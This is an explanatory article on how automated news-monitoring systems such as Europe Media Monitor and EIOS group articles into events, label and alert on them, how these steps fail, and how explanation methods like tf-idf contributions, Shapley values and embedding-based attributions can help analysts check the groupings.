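# Explaining the outputs of automated news-monitoring systems to human analysts

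## What does a news-monitoring system decide, and what can go wrong?

A news-monitoring system is software that collects news articles as publishers post them and sorts them for analysts in health agencies, governments, companies and newsrooms, who could never read them all. It groups articles that report the same event, meaning something that happened at a particular time and place. It also assigns topic labels such as "disease outbreak" or "earthquake", and sends an alert when a group or topic passes some threshold of volume, novelty or relevance. The analysts must judge whether the groups, labels and alerts are right and whether anyone should act on them. An explanation of an output is anything that helps them make that judgement, such as the words that triggered a label or the list of articles behind an alert. What an explanation needs to contain depends on which decisions the software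 makes and how those decisions fail.

Automated news-monitoring systems replaced press clipping, in which staff cut articles out of newspapers and combined them into an in-house digest. Steinberger, Podavini and colleagues (2016) describe this change in *Observing Trends in Automated Multilingual Media Analysis*. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, started their own system, Europe Media Monitor (EMM), in 2002. In 2015 EMM gathered about 220,000 articles a day in 70 languages. According to the Joint Research Centre's *About EMM* page, last updated in May 2026, it gathers about 500,000 pages a day in 80 languages from more than 20,000 websites.

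Most users are public bodies. The Joint Research Centre's brochure *Europe Media Monitor* (2016) lists users including the EU agencies for disease control and food safety, the border agency Frontex, Europol, the African Union and the European Parliament. The World Health Organization (WHO) leads a related system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), whose core it built with the Joint Research Centre. More than 110 countries and around 30 organisations use EIOS, according to HTWorld's *WHO upgrades public health intelligence system* (2025). Its users in Ghana include the health service, the veterinary directorate and the disaster agency, according to the November newsletter from EIOS (2025). *Modelling the drivers of outbreak communication in online media news* repeats some estimates that about 65% of first news about infectious-disease events comes from informal sources such as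 press reports and the internet, which gives health agencies a particular reason to watch the press. Journalists have also had their own systems, including SUMMA, an EU research project that Priberam's *Online news clustering for crosslingual media monitoring* describes.

### One article's path through the system

Suppose a regional newspaper in Poland reports several cases of tuberculosis at a school. EMM's programs visit news sites as often as every five minutes, so they soon find the article. They identify its language and check whether it duplicates an article already in the system. Dozens of newspapers can print the same agency dispatch, and without this check one report would count as dozens. Other modules each add information, such as the people, organisations and places in the text. The system must also decide which place a name refers to, since many places share a name. Steinberger,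 Pouliquen and van der Goot (2009), in *An introduction to the Europe Media Monitor family of applications*, count 15 places called Paris and 32 called Washington.

EMM groups articles separately in each language, and by 2015 it offered readers machine translation into English from fourteen languages. Other systems compare articles across languages directly. *Hierarchical Level-Wise News Article Clustering via Multilingual Matryoshka Embeddings* (2025) presents one such method, which can also group the same articles broadly by theme or narrowly by story.

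To compare two articles, a program has to turn each into numbers. The older method gives a word a high score if it is frequent in the article and rare in most others, so "tuberculosis" counts for a lot and "yesterday" for almost nothing. The newer method uses a neural network to turn each article into a list of numbers called an embedding. Articles with similar meanings get similar embeddings, even if they share few words.

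The system then groups related articles. In the design that Steinberger, Pouliquen and van der Goot describe, EMM regroups the news every ten minutes, using articles from the last four hours or more, and titles each group after its most central article. If at least 10% of the articles in a new group also appear in a group from the previous round, EMM links the two groups, and older articles stay attached while new ones keep arriving.

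Commercial systems can work differently. For *Real-time News Story Identification* (2025), Škvorc, Ivačič and colleagues worked with a media-monitoring company whose archive holds over 85 million articles from eight countries between Slovenia and Albania. The company's software compares every pair of articles, connects those whose similarity is above a threshold, and then groups articles that are densely connected to one another. The threshold has no mathematically correct value, so when the researchers rebuilt the method, they adjusted it until the company's evaluators found the groups satisfactory. The live system also groups only the results of a client's search, so the same article can be grouped with different articles under different queries. The researchers set out to replace the method because they found the outcomes "inconsistent and arbitrary".

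EMM also assigns our Polish article a topic label, using rules that people write, often the institutional users themselves. A rule may require certain words to occur together or near each other, or it may give words positive and negative weights and set a minimum total. A relevance filter then determines who sees the article. MedISys, the public-health edition of EMM, keeps reports of possible health threats and drops the rest. Finally, MedISys compares the past day's number of articles for a pair such as Poland and tuberculosis with a two-week average, and sends an alert if the rise is unusual. Because it counts articles across languages, a user in Lisbon may get the alert before any Portuguese newspaper has the story.

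### Where language models have come in

Language models now do parts of almost every step. In an early example, *Large Language Model Enhanced Clustering for News Event Detection* (Tarekegn, 2024) used OpenAI's models on about 15,000 articles to refine keywords, compute embeddings, and write a summary and a topic label for each group, but still used a conventional method to form the groups.

The pipeline for *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of 118 million state-media articles, embeds and groups single facts instead of whole articles. Language models extract the facts from articles in English, Russian and Ukrainian and phrase each one so that it makes sense without the article. For the Russian and Ukrainian articles, the model writes the facts in English, so extraction and translation happen in one step. *NTS-CoT* (2026) uses a language model, rather than a threshold,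 to decide whether two news summaries describe the same event. The model judges the summaries pair by pair, and embeddings are used only to find candidates.

This should help with similar events, since a model comparing two summaries can detect that the places differ. But it also adds a step where mistakes can happen. If a summary omits the detail that distinguishes two events, later steps can't recover it, and an analyst who checks the grouping will find that it follows reasonably from a bad summary.

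Some topic labels now come from language models. *FrenchNews-7* (2026) offers 87,637 French articles for training classifiers, with labels taken from the publisher's web address for 72.2% of them and from a language model for the other 27.8%. A classifier trained on this collection therefore learns partly from another model's guesses. At the reporting stage, *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (2025) describes software that groups passages from documents on a crisis, then writes questions, answers with citations, and an executive summary. An analyst using such software may start from finished prose, several steps away from any source.

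The large public systems are also moving toward language models, but they keep more of their older methods. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Scientific background* page of November 2025, language models now help with topic classification and multilingual text. WHO's *Collaboration* page was written before version 2.0 of EIOS launched in October 2025, while that version was still in development. It describes topic labels based on word rules in many languages, and WHO's plans to supplement those rules with embeddings and language models. EIOS (2025) reported in September that WHO's Africa office had added its own text classifier, which highlights likely public-health alerts in the EIOS portal.

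### Five errors and two explosions

In an invented example, an explosion damages a chemical plant in a port city on Monday, and twelve articles report it. On Thursday a fireworks depot in the same city blows up, and eight articles report that. The two sets of articles share most of their vocabulary, such as "explosion", "smoke", "firefighters", "injured", "the mayor" and the name of the city. They differ mainly in the few words that give the site, the day, the cause and the number of people hurt. The system puts all twenty articles into one group under the title "Explosion shakes port city".

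This is a false merge, in which articles about different events end up in one group. Škvorc and colleagues give an everyday example. A report on a football match between teams A and B reads much like a report on a match between C and D, so a system that relies on general text similarity groups them together. EMM's rule for linking groups can also cause a false merge. Coverage of the plant continues through the week, so Monday's group stays active. If one late follow-up on the plant is grouped with the eight reports on the depot, it makes up a ninth of the new group, which could be enough overlap for EMM to link Thursday's explosion to Monday's.

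Raising the similarity threshold reduces false merges but causes more false splits, which spread articles about one event over several groups. Reports on the plant's evacuation, the chemicals in the smoke and the owner's safety record might end up in three groups, and an analyst who opened only one would think the event was smaller than it was. Škvorc and colleagues give the example of elections, which newspapers cover from so many angles that articles on the same vote can have little text in common. A threshold low enough to group those articles will probably also merge reports on some separate football matches.

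A wrong topic is a label that does not fit the article or group. If the merged group is labelled "chemical accident", its eight articles about fireworks get that label too. Rules that match words produce odder errors. Steinberger and colleagues mention articles about a music producer's new song that contained the words "tuberculosis" and "sick" and so could pass for reports of an outbreak. Because EMM searches for the words of all languages at once, a user who follows the symptom "pain" may receive French articles about bread. A person who opens the article will spot either mistake in seconds.

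A false alert reports something that did not happen or does not merit the analyst's attention. Suppose the system alerts on any group of more than fifteen articles. Neither explosion has that many on its own, but the merged group does, so the system alerts the analyst to one large, growing incident that never took place. Mistaken labels can also cause false alerts, because a few dozen mislabeled reviews of the song would raise the day's count for tuberculosis.

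The last error is the missed event, which happened and appeared in the news but never reached the analyst as an event. Thursday's explosion could be missed because it arrives as more coverage of a story the analyst has already dealt with, and it may get no alert of its own. Small events are also at risk, and most events in the news are small. In a test set that Škvorc and colleagues labelled, 6,400 Slovene articles covered 4,028 stories, 3,199 of which had only one article. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Albanian news, where 8,358 articles form 3,551 event groups with a median of one article and a maximum of 48. An alert triggered only by a high volume of articles will miss most of these small events, and the system will have no output to explain for them.

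The explosions example shows how one error can cause others. A single false merge produced a wrong label, a false alert and possibly a missed event, so an analyst who rejects the alert without checking the grouping leaves the false merge uncorrected.

### How much of the output deserves trust

*Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how South Korea's disease control agency used EIOS from June to October 2023. The agency's dashboard collected 99,945 articles and other items, about 650 a day. Eight trained staff screened the incoming information and kept 2,844 signals, or 2.8%, that met the agency's criteria for a possible threat. After checks against official statements, embassies and other sources, 425 events remained, or about three a day. That is 0.4% of the number of articles.

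Eight of the events reached the agency through EIOS an average of 20 days before WHO posted them. During the period, WHO also posted five events that the agency did not recognise as events. Kim and colleagues suggest this may be because national and international standards differ. Whether a system has missed an event therefore depends partly on whose criteria are used.

Now imagine an automatic relevance filter in front of those eight people. It has 95% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 95% of relevant articles, and 95% specificity, meaning that it leaves 95% of irrelevant ones alone. If 0.4% of articles are relevant, then 100,000 articles contain 400 relevant ones, and the filter flags 380 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 99,600, which is 4,980. The share of flagged articles that are relevant comes to

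0.95 × 0.004 / (0.95 × 0.004 + 0.05 × 0.996) ≈ 0.07,

or about 7%. Thirteen of every fourteen flagged articles are noise. For half of the flagged articles to be relevant, the specificity would have to rise to about 99.6%.

This is an illustration, not a measurement of EIOS. The agency counted events rather than relevant articles, and many articles can cover one event. The events also did not all come from the 99,945, since only 313 of the 425 came through the EIOS dashboard and the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, an older disease-news service. If the 2,844 signals are the better guide to relevance, the same filter is right about 36% of the time, which is much better but still less than half.

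The seller of such a filter could truthfully call it 95% accurate, but a filter that flagged nothing would be 99.6% accurate. Steinberger and colleagues warn users about figures of this sort. Their example is software that rates the tone of articles, which can score well overall simply because most articles are neutral and neutral articles are easy to spot. They would rather have analysts open a number of the articles behind any result to get "an intuitive confidence measure", and they call this ability to go back to the originals indispensable. EMM can only partly guarantee it. For copyright reasons, the system deletes the full text after analysis and keeps the extracted data, the title and the first few words. An analyst who wants to know whether the tuberculosis article is about a school or a song therefore has to follow the link, which works only if the publisher has left the page up.

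## What counts as an explanation of its output?

An analyst who opens the group "Explosion shakes port city" and asks why the twenty articles in it are together could get three quite different answers, all of which people call explanations.

One kind of explanation is the evidence behind the output. Here, the evidence is the list of twenty articles, perhaps with the sentences about an explosion highlighted. It comes without an argument, so the analyst has to read the articles and work out whether they belong together.

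Another kind of explanation is a justification, which gives reasons that would support the output: "These articles all report an explosion in the same city in the same week, with smoke, injuries and firefighters." These reasons are true and make a decent argument for grouping the articles, even though the grouping is wrong.

The last, an account of the computation, describes what the software did. Suppose the system uses EMM's linking rule, which requires an overlap of at least 10%. The system grouped the late follow-up on the plant, which was already in Monday's group, with the eight depot reports. The follow-up made up 11% of the new group, so the system linked that group to Monday's.

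The justification therefore describes the articles accurately but misdescribes how the system grouped them. The linking step did not compare cities, dates or injuries. Shared vocabulary probably mattered earlier, when the follow-up was grouped with the depot reports, but the other eleven articles on the plant were added only because they were already linked to the follow-up. Without the follow-up, the system would have kept the explosions apart, even though the justification would still fit the remaining nineteen articles word for word.

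An analyst who believed the justification would trust the system to separate explosions in different cities. But the linking rule lets one stray article join two large stories, wherever the events happened, and an analyst who knew the rule would worry about this.

In another system, the same justification could be close to the truth. The media-monitoring company that Škvorc and colleagues worked with connects pairs of articles whose similarity exceeds a threshold, so shared vocabulary could be why its articles are grouped together. Checking the justification against the articles is not enough to tell whether it describes how the system grouped them.

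### Faithful and plausible

The usual names for this distinction are faithfulness and plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. The paper gives the example of a separate component trained on human-written reasons to write a reason for each decision. It learns what good reasons sound like, but its text isn't guaranteed to match the decision. A language model given the twenty finished articles and asked to explain the group is in much the same position, since it had no part in the grouping.

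Jacovi and Goldberg imagine software that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better with this software than without it, because the silly-looking highlights would make them suspicious, but the highlights would not show how the software reached its output. An explanation can therefore help people and be unfaithful, so better user performance in a study does not prove faithfulness. People also cannot judge faithfulness by looking, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Researchers have to test it on the model itself, for instance by deleting the words that supposedly mattered and checking whether the output changes.

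Whether an analyst needs a faithful explanation depends on the task. The evidence may be enough to decide whether one group is right, and a justification can at least direct attention to the relevant sentences. But a justification is one-sided, so it can make a false merge look sensible by listing everything the articles have in common and leaving out the two dates. To predict where the system will fail next, or to fix it, the analyst needs a reasonably faithful explanation.

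An explanation can at best be reasonably faithful to the model. If it is simpler than the model, it loses information, so on some inputs it won't match the model's behavior. Jacovi and Goldberg call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead. For example, an explanation method might be faithful enough for a model that judges whether film reviews are positive, but not for one that answers questions.

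### One output, the whole system, or a comparison

Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation covers one output or a small set of them, and a global explanation covers the system's behaviour as a whole. For example, a rule for the label "chemical accident" might give an article four points for "chemical", three for "explosion" and minus five for "film", and require a total of six. That list of weights is a global explanation. A report on the fireworks depot explosion that mentions Monday's chemical plant in passing would score seven and wrongly receive the label. The sum of four and three is a local explanation of that label, but the analyst could not learn from it that "film" counts against the label.

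Both explanations are easy to produce here because the rule was designed to be readable. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NISTIR 8312), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) call such models self-interpretable, because the model is its own explanation. The network that turns an article into an embedding has no such readable list of weights, so developers rely on post hoc explanations, which a separate procedure computes after the decision. Many of these procedures work without access to the model's internals. They run the model on altered inputs, such as the same article with some words missing, and record how the output changes.

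Researchers disagree about whether readable models are less accurate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose position Phillips and colleagues summarise, argues that they often are not, and that for high-stakes decisions people should avoid an opaque model unless they can show that no readable one matches it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a model that is supposed to be readable by design should face the same tests as any post hoc method. For example, researchers had treated attention, a set of weights that some neural networks compute over the words of a text, as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on how faithful it was.

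News-monitoring systems often combine rules that people can understand with representations that they can't. An analyst can understand the rule "group two articles if their similarity exceeds 0.75", but the similarity may come from two embeddings that the analyst can't interpret. Saying "These articles scored 0.83" would then describe the last step exactly but barely help the analyst.

Analysts often have a particular alternative in mind. An analyst who asks "Why are the depot reports in the plant group and not in a group of their own?" wants a contrastive explanation, which gives the reason the system produced this output instead of another. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a review of 100 articles on user studies, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) list "why-not" and "what-if" among the questions that explanations address. They also find that researchers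 still use terms such as explainability, interpretability and transparency interchangeably, so it is worth checking what a product's "explanations" actually are.

One way to answer a contrastive question is with a counterfactual, a small change to the input that would have changed the output. The port-city group has at least two. Without the late follow-up, the new group would have shared no articles with Monday's, and the system would not have linked them. The system also would not have linked them if two more newspapers had covered the depot, because the follow-up would then have been one article in eleven, or 9%. Both counterfactuals are true, but only the first identifies the article that caused the error. Phillips and colleagues note that counterfactual methods often present a single case even where many very different ones exist. An analyst who saw only the second counterfactual might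 conclude that false merges come from thin coverage.

### Two official standards

NIST's report sets out four principles for systems that are meant to be explainable. The "explanation" principle requires a system to supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. This is very easy to meet, since the evidence or reasons need not be correct, informative or even intelligible. The "meaningful" principle requires that the intended audience understand the explanation, so an account of the linking rule might meet it for the system's developer but not for a public-health analyst.

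The "explanation accuracy" principle requires an explanation to correctly reflect why the system generated the output, or how the system works. This principle is close to faithfulness, and the justification for the port-city group fails to meet it. Phillips and colleagues keep it separate from decision accuracy. An explanation can be accurate or inaccurate whether the group it explains is correct or a false merge.

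Under the "knowledge limits" principle, a system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output. Phillips and colleagues give the example of bird-identification software, which should decline to answer if the picture shows an apple or a bird too blurry to identify. In news monitoring, an article in a language the system does not support might fall outside its design conditions, and a link between groups that share 11% of their articles might be too uncertain to report when the rule requires 10%. Phillips and colleagues found little work on how to evaluate this principle, as of 2021.

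The principles can conflict. "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" is clear to almost anyone and short enough for an emergency, but it doesn't explain why forecasters issued the warning. News alerts involve the same tradeoff between brevity and explanation, though they can link to a fuller account.

NIST's report also concludes that people do not meet the four principles very well. In experiments on "choice blindness", participants gave reasons for choices they had never made. An analyst's stated reasons for merging two groups may likewise be justifications formed after the decision.

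The main US standard for intelligence analysis covers both the thinking and the written product. It tells analysts to be aware of their own assumptions and reasoning and to use techniques that expose bias, and it has agencies review finished products against its standards. Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. It requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources, and to follow nine "tradecraft" standards. Analysts must

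- describe the quality and credibility of their sources,
- express and explain uncertainty,
- distinguish information from assumptions and judgements,
- consider alternatives,
- show why the analysis matters to its reader,
- argue clearly and logically,
- explain how a judgement has changed or stayed the same,
- make accurate judgements, and
- use visual material where it helps.

The U.S. Intelligence Community website, which dates the latest revision to June 2023, lists the same nine.

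Several of these standards would have helped with the port-city group. An analyst who considered alternatives would have asked whether there were two explosions, and one who explained changes would have had to say why the story suddenly grew from twelve articles to twenty. The standard on distinguishing information from judgements is the hardest to apply to software. "Twelve articles report an explosion at the plant" is information, and "these twenty articles report one incident" is a judgement, but the analyst sees that judgement as a finished group on a screen and can easily mistake it for information.

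The directive also defines "likely" as a probability of 55–80% and "very likely" as 80–95%, and it bars analysts from combining a confidence level with a likelihood in one sentence. A similarity score of 0.83 can be placed on this scale only if someone has checked how often pairs of articles with that score report the same event.

Directive 203 applies to analysts and their products, not to software, although researchers have since based a scorecard for AI systems on it. The Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, examined whether AI can meet the standards and called for an update to make clear who owns the analysis. Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has since partly answered that question by keeping staff responsible for analysis that draws on AI. Staff must also be able to review, challenge and reject what the AI produces. Where relevant, agencies must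 design AI so that staff can meet Directive 203, and they must keep data traceable from input to output as far as practicable. For the port-city group, a list of the twenty articles would provide much of that traceability without explaining the linking rule. The analyst would then have the evidence but would still have to supply the reasons.

### Explaining the event instead of the system

Kolajo and Daramola (2024) argue in *A conceptual framework for human-centric and semantics-based explainable event detection* that event detectors lack explanations designed around people. Their proposed framework for event detection, HUSEED, combines explanation methods with semantic technologies, which store concepts and the relations between them in a form that software can use. The aim is to tell users who did what, when, where, why and how.

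Explaining Monday's explosion is different from explaining why the system put the depot reports in the same group. A good explanation of the explosion might be that a valve failed at the chemical plant, a tank blew up in the afternoon, and the fire then spread to a warehouse. An analyst would be glad to have this, but even if every detail were right, the analyst would know nothing more about the grouping. Phillips and colleagues make the same distinction when they discuss human explanations, separating "why did you arrive at this conclusion" from "why did an event occur?"

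An account of the event can still expose a mistake. If the software listed every answer it found, the port-city group would have two dates, two sites and two causes, and the analyst would see the false merge at once. If it chose one answer for each question, it could produce a coherent description of an explosion that never happened, with the plant's location and the depot's cause. The second design seems more natural, because a form with one space for "when" is built on the assumption that the group contains one event.

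Kolajo and Daramola expect their kind of explanation to lead to trustworthy and transparent models that more people will adopt. They illustrate the framework with detecting the first report of a story and detecting fake news, but present no new data. It is therefore unclear whether analysts who get such explanations catch more errors. That may depend on whether the software shows or hides conflicting details.

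### Why groups are harder to explain than labels

When a system assigns a topic label such as "chemical accident", someone has already defined the label or at least collected examples of it. An explanation can point to the words that made the article fit. The other articles published that day usually don't affect the label.

A group consists of whatever articles the system puts in it, with no definition set in advance, and one article's place can depend on all the others. Article A may resemble B, and B may resemble C, while A and C have little in common. A and C are then grouped because of B, and an analyst can't discover this by comparing only A and C. In the port-city group, the late follow-up on the plant corresponds to B.

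Contrastive questions also become harder. With ten possible labels, an analyst who asks "why not another?" has nine alternatives, but twenty articles can be divided into groups in about 52 trillion ways. Nearly all of these are absurd, but several may be sensible. An insurer might want the plant's explosion, evacuation and safety record in one group, while a health agency might want the reports on toxic smoke by themselves. *A Knowledge-Based Framework for Urban Event Detection via Temporal Knowledge Graphs* (2025) makes this choice explicit with "adjustable event granularity", which lets users set how finely the method divides events. *SEOE*, a framework for scoring systems that detect events of any type, describes automatic evaluation as highly challenging for a related reason, which is that the possible labels are varied and unconstrained.

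Whether a grouping is correct depends on what the group is supposed to contain. If it is supposed to contain one event, at one time and place, then grouping articles about the plant with articles about the depot is a mistake. If it is supposed to cover industrial accidents in the city that week, the same twenty articles are fine. So the articles are together partly because a person decided how broad a group should be, often by adjusting a threshold until the results looked right. An explanation that lists only what the articles have in common leaves out that decision.

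## How can a system show why articles were grouped as one event?

An older kind of system, which compares articles by their words, might group a report on Monday's explosion at the chemical plant (article A) with one on Thursday's explosion at the fireworks depot (article B). An analyst can find out exactly how the words led to that decision. Most of the methods below try to provide a similar explanation for systems whose calculations can't be interpreted as directly.

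### Adding up the words

The usual way to score words is tf-idf, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". A textbook page, Stanford NLP's *Tf-idf weighting* (2008), defines it as a product:

tf-idf = (times the word occurs in the article) × (rarity of the word in the collection)

To calculate a word's rarity, systems usually divide the number of articles in the collection by the number that contain the word, then take the logarithm. In a collection of 100,000 articles, a word that occurs in 1,000 of them has a rarity of log₁₀(100) = 2, and a word that occurs in 10,000 has a rarity of 1. A word that occurs in every article has a rarity of 0, so it has no effect, however often an article repeats it.

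Each article becomes a list of weights, with one entry for every word in the vocabulary. Real lists have many thousands of entries, nearly all of them zero, but five words are enough here: the city's name, "explosion", "plant", "chemical" and "fireworks". In that order, let

A = (2, 2, 1, 2, 0)

B = (2, 2, 0, 0, 2)

"Plant" has a weight of only 1 because articles about gardens, power stations and carmakers use it too.

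To compare the lists, the system computes their cosine similarity. It multiplies the two weights for each word, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of both lists. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and dividing by it stops long articles from scoring high just because they contain more words. The products are 4 for the city's name, 4 for "explosion" and 0 for the rest, so

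cosine = 8 / (√13 × √12) ≈ 0.64

Two articles with no words in common score 0, and two with the same words in the same proportions score 1. If the similarity threshold is 0.60, the system merges A and B.

The explanation can be read directly from the sum. The city's name contributes 4/12.49 = 0.32, "explosion" contributes another 0.32, and no other word contributes anything. An analyst can see from this that the system merged the articles because both name the city and mention an explosion. The explanation is faithful, but these two shared words are obviously a bad reason to treat the articles as one event.

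Deleting the city's name from both articles gives a counterfactual. The lists shrink to (2, 1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 0, 2), the cosine falls to 4/(3 × 2.83) = 0.47, and the system would not group the articles. The score falls by only 0.17, although the name contributed 0.32 to the sum, because both lists are shorter without the name and "explosion" makes up more of what is left. Even in this very transparent system, there are two answers to how much the city's name mattered, 0.32 and 0.17.

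### Sharing out the score with Shapley values

A third answer uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies this rule to a model's features under the name SHAP. Here the players are the five words and the payout is the 0.64.

Imagine starting with two empty articles, whose similarity counts as 0, and putting the words back one at a time. Each word gets credit for the change in similarity when it arrives. That change depends on which words are already there, so the rule averages it over every possible order, of which five words have 120. As a formula, the Shapley value of word i is

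φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

M is the number of words. The sum runs over every set S of words that excludes i, and v(S) is the similarity when only the words in S are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the M words in which exactly the words in S come before i.

If the city's name is added first, the similarity rises from 0 to 1, because two articles that consist of the same single word are identical. If it is added last, the similarity rises from 0.47 to 0.64. The average increase over all 120 orders is 0.46.

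| Word | Contribution to the sum | Drop in score if deleted | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's name | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| "explosion" | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| "plant" | 0 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| "chemical" | 0 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| "fireworks" | 0 | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| Total | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

Unlike the effects of deletion, the Shapley values add up to the score. Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only way of dividing up the score that has this property and two others. First, an absent feature gets a value of zero. Second, a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present.

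The negative values may be the most useful part for an analyst looking for false merges. "Chemical" and "fireworks" distinguish the two explosions, and a display based on the first column would leave them out. But negative values are only a hint of a false merge, because a correctly grouped follow-up on the plant would also introduce new words with negative values, such as "lawsuit".

The values also depend on the weight given to an absent word. In the table that weight is 0, but it could instead be the word's average weight in the analyst's feed. If the feed covered only this city, and the city's name had weight 2 in every article, replacing the name's weight with its average would change nothing, so its Shapley value would be exactly 0. Both methods are valid. Using zeros explains why A and B score 0.64 rather than 0, while using averages explains why they score differently from two typical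 articles about the city, which is probably closer to what a local analyst wants to know.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of this kind rests on such choices, and they propose a ten-item checklist so that researchers at least report them. They also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. An analyst who sees a bar chart of word scores should therefore ask what the software put in place of the missing words.

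For longer texts, software also has to estimate Shapley values from a sample of word subsets, because the number of subsets grows from 32 for five words to more than a billion for thirty.

### What embeddings take away

A system based on embeddings can compute the same cosine, but the entries in its lists don't correspond to individual words. It could report that entry 212 contributed 0.01 to the score, but nobody would know what entry 212 stands for. The network also mixes each word with its neighbours before it produces the list. This mixing helps match "blast" in one article with "explosion" in another, but it also means the score can't be split exactly into contributions from individual words.

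Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* that an explanation of similarity should score pairs of words, one from each text. Scoring one word at a time is not enough because similarity depends on both texts jointly. For example, the effect of "fireworks" in article B depends on what is in article A.

The integrated Jacobians method produces a table showing how much each pair of words contributed to the similarity between two articles. It moves step by step from an uninformative reference text to the real one and records how the similarity changes. In one version, the contributions are guaranteed to add up to the similarity score, but developers have to retrain the embedding model first. An approximate version works without retraining. Both take a lot of computation because they need two backward passes through the network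 for each value in the embedding. With a 1,000-value embedding, explaining one pair of articles would take 2,000 passes.

An approach that needs less computation keeps a separate embedding for every word, matches each word with its closest counterpart in the other text, and adds up the match scores. The matches are easy to draw as lines between two articles, but they can mislead because a word's embedding in the last layer of the network also reflects much of its context. A match between "smoke" in one article and "smoke" in the other may depend heavily on the surrounding sentences.

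Developers can instead build the embedding out of parts that have names. Opitz and colleagues describe a model that divides its embedding into aspects of meaning. It gives "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" a similarity of 0.76, and the breakdown shows that the shared concepts raise the score while the different numbers lower it. News systems could do something similar with the method of Škvorc and colleagues, who join two lists end to end, one for an article's general content and one for the people, places and organisations it names, so that reports of football matches between different teams look different. If a system compares these joined lists by cosine, the score splits exactly into a part for content and a part for names. An analyst still couldn't trace the content part to individual words, but could see when the names had contributed little.

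Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, go further by making every entry the answer to a yes/no question, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. For the port-city articles, "Does the article describe an explosion?" would get 1 for both, and "Does the article mention fireworks?" would get 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The software explains a group by listing the questions that get a yes for every article in it.

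The number of questions is a problem, with 13,914 at the most detailed level and 213 at the broadest. Detailed questions gave better embeddings but longer explanations, and the third of the four levels, with 3,462 questions, seemed the best compromise. Replacing detailed questions with broader ones that they imply shortened the explanations without hurting performance. However, Oda and colleagues only counted questions and did not test whether people understood a group better after reading them. Small trained models predict the answers from an ordinary, unreadable embedding rather than from the article's text, so part of the method remains opaque.

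Opitz and colleagues conclude that none of these methods can guarantee a faithful explanation, and they suggest treating each as a separate piece of evidence. Several such pieces of evidence indicated that negation had little effect on similarity scores from the models of 2023 and 2024. One study also found that similarity depended more on shared nouns than on shared verbs. If that still holds for the model in a news system, it will rate "Company X buys Company Y" and "Company X sues Company Y" as rather similar, and an analyst should know this before reading any word scores.

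### From pairs to groups

So far the explanations have been about two articles, but in a group two articles may be together only because of a third.

Suppose the developers fix the port-city merge by making the system ignore place names. A and B now score 0.47, below the threshold of 0.60. A newspaper then prints article C, a round-up of the week's bad news from the city, with weights of 2 for "explosion", 1 for "plant", 1 for "chemical" and 2 for "fireworks". C scores 0.74 with A and 0.89 with B. If an article needs only one link to join a group, all three end up in the same group.

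This is single-link clustering, and Stanford NLP's *Single-link and complete-link clustering* calls the effect chaining. Because the method compares two groups only at their closest point, a chain can extend through many articles until its two ends have almost nothing in common. Complete-link clustering avoids chains by requiring every pair in a group to be similar enough. It would put C with B and leave A alone. However, with this method one odd article can break up a group that most people would keep together.

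For a single-link group, the accurate explanation of why A and B are together is the path between them: A to C at 0.74, then C to B at 0.89. Anyone who opens C will see the problem. The group's average similarity would be a much worse explanation because, at 0.70, it is comfortably above the threshold and doesn't show that A and B failed to match.

The media-monitoring company's system is harder to explain. Škvorc and colleagues report that it finds densely linked articles with the Louvain method, which compares the number of links between two sets with the number expected by chance, given the total number of links. Suppose the twelve plant articles all link to one another, the eight depot articles do too, and a single link joins the two sets, which makes 95 links. If a client's search returned only these twenty articles, the number of links expected between the sets by chance would be about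 40. There is only one, so the method keeps the sets apart. If the search also returned thousands of other articles, with 5,000 links in total, the expected number would be less than one. The single link would then be more than expected, so the method would join the sets.

Those figures are for the method's standard setting, and the company adjusted its setting by hand. Still, the same twenty articles with the same similarity scores can form one group or two depending on unrelated articles about football or the weather, and an explanation based only on the articles in the group cannot show this.

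Many systems also add rules on top of similarity, and these are easy to explain. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026) groups financial articles about one company on one day if they have the same main tag and their similarity reaches 0.80. It then compares each day's group with the centre of any running story. The centre stays frozen so that a story can't drift towards the topic of the latest coverage. Each tag also has its own limit on how long a story stays open. A complete explanation of why an article joined a story would give the tag, the similarity to the frozen centre, and the story's age. The paper found that 55% of all articles were follow-ups to a running story, so analysts would need this explanation most often.

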